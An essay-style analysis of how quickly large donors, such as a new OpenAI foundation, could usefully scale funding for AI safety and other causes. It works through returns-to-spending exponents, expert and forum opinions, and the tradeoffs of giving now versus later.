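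Another reader thought that the writer underestimated the difficulty. Coefficient Giving directed just over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and 2025 was its first year above $1 billion, so this reader didn't think a new foundation was timid if it planned to match that in its first year of serious giving. The reader wanted a public commitment to increase giving quickly, perhaps to 5 per cent of assets by 2028. The two disagreed much less about the third year than about the first.

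The writer thought that OpenAI itself should pay for alignment work and that the foundation could give to causes such as global health, and wasn't claiming that AI safety research could use $25 billion. GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply, funds programmes that save a life for about $5,000. The writer guessed that with perhaps ten times as much money, GiveWell could raise that limit to $6,000 and find many more projects. If so, a tenfold rise in spending would reduce the marginal return by only a sixth, which corresponds to a returns exponent of about 0.92.

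That guess is very optimistic. In a separate discussion, another forum user thought that if GiveWell had to allocate $10 billion, its marginal returns would be at least several times lower. A threefold fall over a tenfold rise in spending implies an exponent of about 0.5. Both figures are intuitions about a field with decades of trials and programmes that can expand to new countries. AI safety has less of either, so disagreement there is likely to be wider.

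### Expectations for development spending

The largest technology companies have raised their budgets, and Amazon and Alphabet plan further increases in 2027. These increases are good evidence that the companies' leaders expect more spending to be worthwhile, but weaker evidence that progress will continue at its present pace, because a company may also spend to keep up with its rivals or to serve existing customers.

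In an undated comment in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, the philosopher Toby Ord expected only "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much". His reasoning concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Ord thought companies could increase the compute for this stage about tenfold before it matched the compute for pretraining, and that they had enough compute for another tenfold increase after that.

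Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 10, and a company increases reinforcement learning tenfold in each of the next two years. The first increase raises total compute from 110 to 200, or 1.8 times. The second raises it to 1,100, or 5.5 times. If each increase improved the model equally, the company would get an excellent return on the first and a much poorer one on the second, with no change in the underlying scaling law. Optimists could therefore be right about the first year and pessimists right about the second.

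Ord adds that reinforcement learning mainly improves skills whose results a computer can check, and only those the industry cares enough about to train heavily. He therefore thinks test scores represent a model's general ability less well than they used to. This could explain some of the disagreement about whether AI is reaching a plateau, because people who follow programming and mathematics tests see faster progress than people who use the same models for work that is hard to check.

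Experts can also expect slower progress and still expect good returns for investors, as the AI Futures Project's revenue figures suggest. Epoch AI's argument about lead times concerns only how soon the compute arrives, not whether it will be worth having.

### What surveys have asked

No one seems to have surveyed experts on what a tenfold increase in AI spending within one year would achieve. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, came closest when it asked how much slower progress would have been with half as much of a particular input.

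We can infer little about a tenfold rise in spending from answers to that question. The table compares four hypothetical experts who hold different beliefs about the returns curve. The present level of progress is set to 1.

| What the expert believes | Progress with half the input | Progress with ten times the input |
|---|---|---|
| Power curve, η = 0.3 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| The same, but capped at twice the present input | 0.81 | 1.2 |
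| Power curve, η = 0.5 | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| The same, but capped at the present input | 0.71 | 1.0 |

The last two experts would give the same survey answer, that progress would have been 29 per cent slower with half the input. Yet one thinks that ten times the input would more than triple progress, and the other thinks it would add nothing. The survey does not pick up this disagreement because a question about halving an input cannot reveal a limit above the present level.

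Some weak survey evidence comes from the safety side. A forum commenter recalled that attendees of the Coordination Forum, a meeting of leading figures in effective altruism, used to be asked about returns, and that a typical answer was that ten times the resources would have three times the impact. That implies an exponent of 0.48, above Cook and Corlouer's 0.3 for research and close to the 0.5 that Wagner-Döbler found for new scientific fields. But the figure rests on one person's memory, and "resources" could mean either a year's spending or everything the movement had.

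Another participant thought even that answer was too gloomy, and doubted that returns would fall so fast if the supply of people merely doubled. With an exponent of 0.48, twice as many people would achieve 1.4 times as much. The same participant accepted that at some point further growth would do harm. Someone else thought the debate had focused too much on the ability of new recruits, arguing that returns fall mainly because the field uses up its best opportunities.

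Hardly anyone has watched a research field multiply its budget within a year, so the experts in a large survey would mostly repeat the same few analogies. It would be more useful to ask the heads of safety organisations what they would do with ten times their budget next January, and then have someone outside each organisation score its plan.

### Sources of the disagreement

Some of the people in these debates disagree about the returns curve itself, but they may also have different things in mind. A grantmaker who funds small charities said the choice there is about particular posts. When a group grows from two staff to four, one of the new people might be an adviser to very rich donors, who gives the group access to money it could not reach before. The later dollars can then achieve more than the earlier ones. Returns can rise this way within one organisation even while they fall steeply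 across the field, because only a limited number of groups are in that position.

Intuitions also depend on the period over which returns are measured. Funding for work on the long-term future once grew very fast with little apparent change in what a marginal dollar achieved. A forum user took this as evidence against steeply falling returns, but noted that returns might still fall quickly within each year.

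People who agree that the field is at its limit today can also disagree about next year if they attribute the limit to different causes. One critic claimed that some large funders could already spend ten times as much without running short of cash, and blamed their lower spending on excessive caution and a lack of skill at expanding grantmaking. The critic saw no reason why these problems would be solved in a year or two rather than next month or never. A funder could in principle stop being too cautious by next month, although that would not make the extra grants good ones. But a board decision would not do much to fix a shortage of experienced managers.

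Beliefs about when AGI will arrive can make large, immediate spending seem either more or less worthwhile. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably matter most if AGI is two to ten years away, and that direct work matters most towards the short end of that range. A longer wait gives people time to gather more resources and understand the problem better. So someone who expects AGI next spring might feel the greatest urgency but still expect a large sum spent at once to achieve less than the same sum spread over several years.

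Donors may also value waiting because they expect to become wiser. In a discussion about whether AI company staff should sell their shares and donate at once, one participant illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose $1 for a favourite project now is worth as much as $1.70 for the same project in a year. If the donor may have found something better by then, $1.40 that they can spend on anything in a year is worth as much as the $1 now. They should then wait if they expect their investments to return more than 40 per cent, rather than the 70 per cent they would need if they could fund only the original project. The usual reply was that funders learn mostly from what they fund, so if everyone in a field waited, they would have little new to learn from.

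Other donors' future giving may matter more than any of this. In Manifund's example, a donor can give $1 billion this year, when everyone else is giving $1 billion, or invest it and give $10 billion later. By then, the $100 billion a year that other AI shareholders might give has also grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. Manifund assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all giving, which is close to assuming a logarithmic curve. The table applies power curves to the same example and counts what the field achieves with $1 billion as 1. The last column assumes that the other donors' money never arrives.

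| Returns exponent | Added by $1 billion now | Added by $10 billion later, if others give $1 trillion | Added by $10 billion later, if others still give $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |

With an exponent of 0.3, giving now is about ten times better than waiting if the other money arrives, and less than a quarter as good if it does not. Two donors who agree about the curve can therefore reach opposite conclusions about when to give if they disagree about whether that money will arrive. The table leaves out the possibility that AI makes every later dollar more productive. In the first row, AI would have to make the later year's spending about ten times as productive to cancel the advantage of giving now.

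The record of past predictions of a surge in donations is not reassuring. One participant had expected a huge rise in donor interest after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, and felt that it never fully came. Another thought the collapse of FTX had hidden growth already under way. Large increases followed, but later than some people had planned for.

MacAskill and Mowshowitz disagree partly about what the money is for. One reader trying to explain their disagreement said that MacAskill thinks the future could be much better or worse even if humanity survives, so he cares a great deal about steering towards the best outcomes. Someone with that aim may find more to do during the intelligence explosion, when the choices are clearer, while someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction has more reason to act before it starts. Another reader wanted early funding for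 protection against nuclear war and pandemics, because the work involves slow steps such as growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories.

The same difficulty affects much smaller decisions. One researcher, who had left AI safety because the pay was too low, thought doubling everyone's income would be a good use of new donations. Another replied that the money could support many people willing to live cheaply, and mentioned a £10,000 grant that led to one of the most highly rated posts on the Alignment Forum. They were comparing the value of keeping one experienced person with that of trying out several unknown ones, so the second researcher might think a budget was badly spent when the first thought it was saturated.

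Several seemingly opposed positions are compatible. For example, a donor with $10 billion could give $0.5 billion in 2027, $1 billion in 2028 and $2 billion in 2029. This would spend 35 per cent of the fund, which is within Manifund's range, without ever more than doubling annual giving. Someone who believes that a tenfold jump would do harm could support this plan. So could someone who wants the OpenAI Foundation to spend $25 billion quickly, provided that most of it goes to causes other than AI safety.

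The disagreement over whether money will still be useful after superintelligence is harder to resolve, because nobody will be able to check who is right until it is too late to change the spending schedule. Cook guesses that money most likely won't be useful, so he favours giving more aggressively now. The fire-alarm setting in his model can also represent a version of the opposite view, if a user makes late spending more productive than earlier spending, as MacAskill expects. Even Mowshowitz accepts that donors may hedge by keeping some money back in case the future differs from what they expect.
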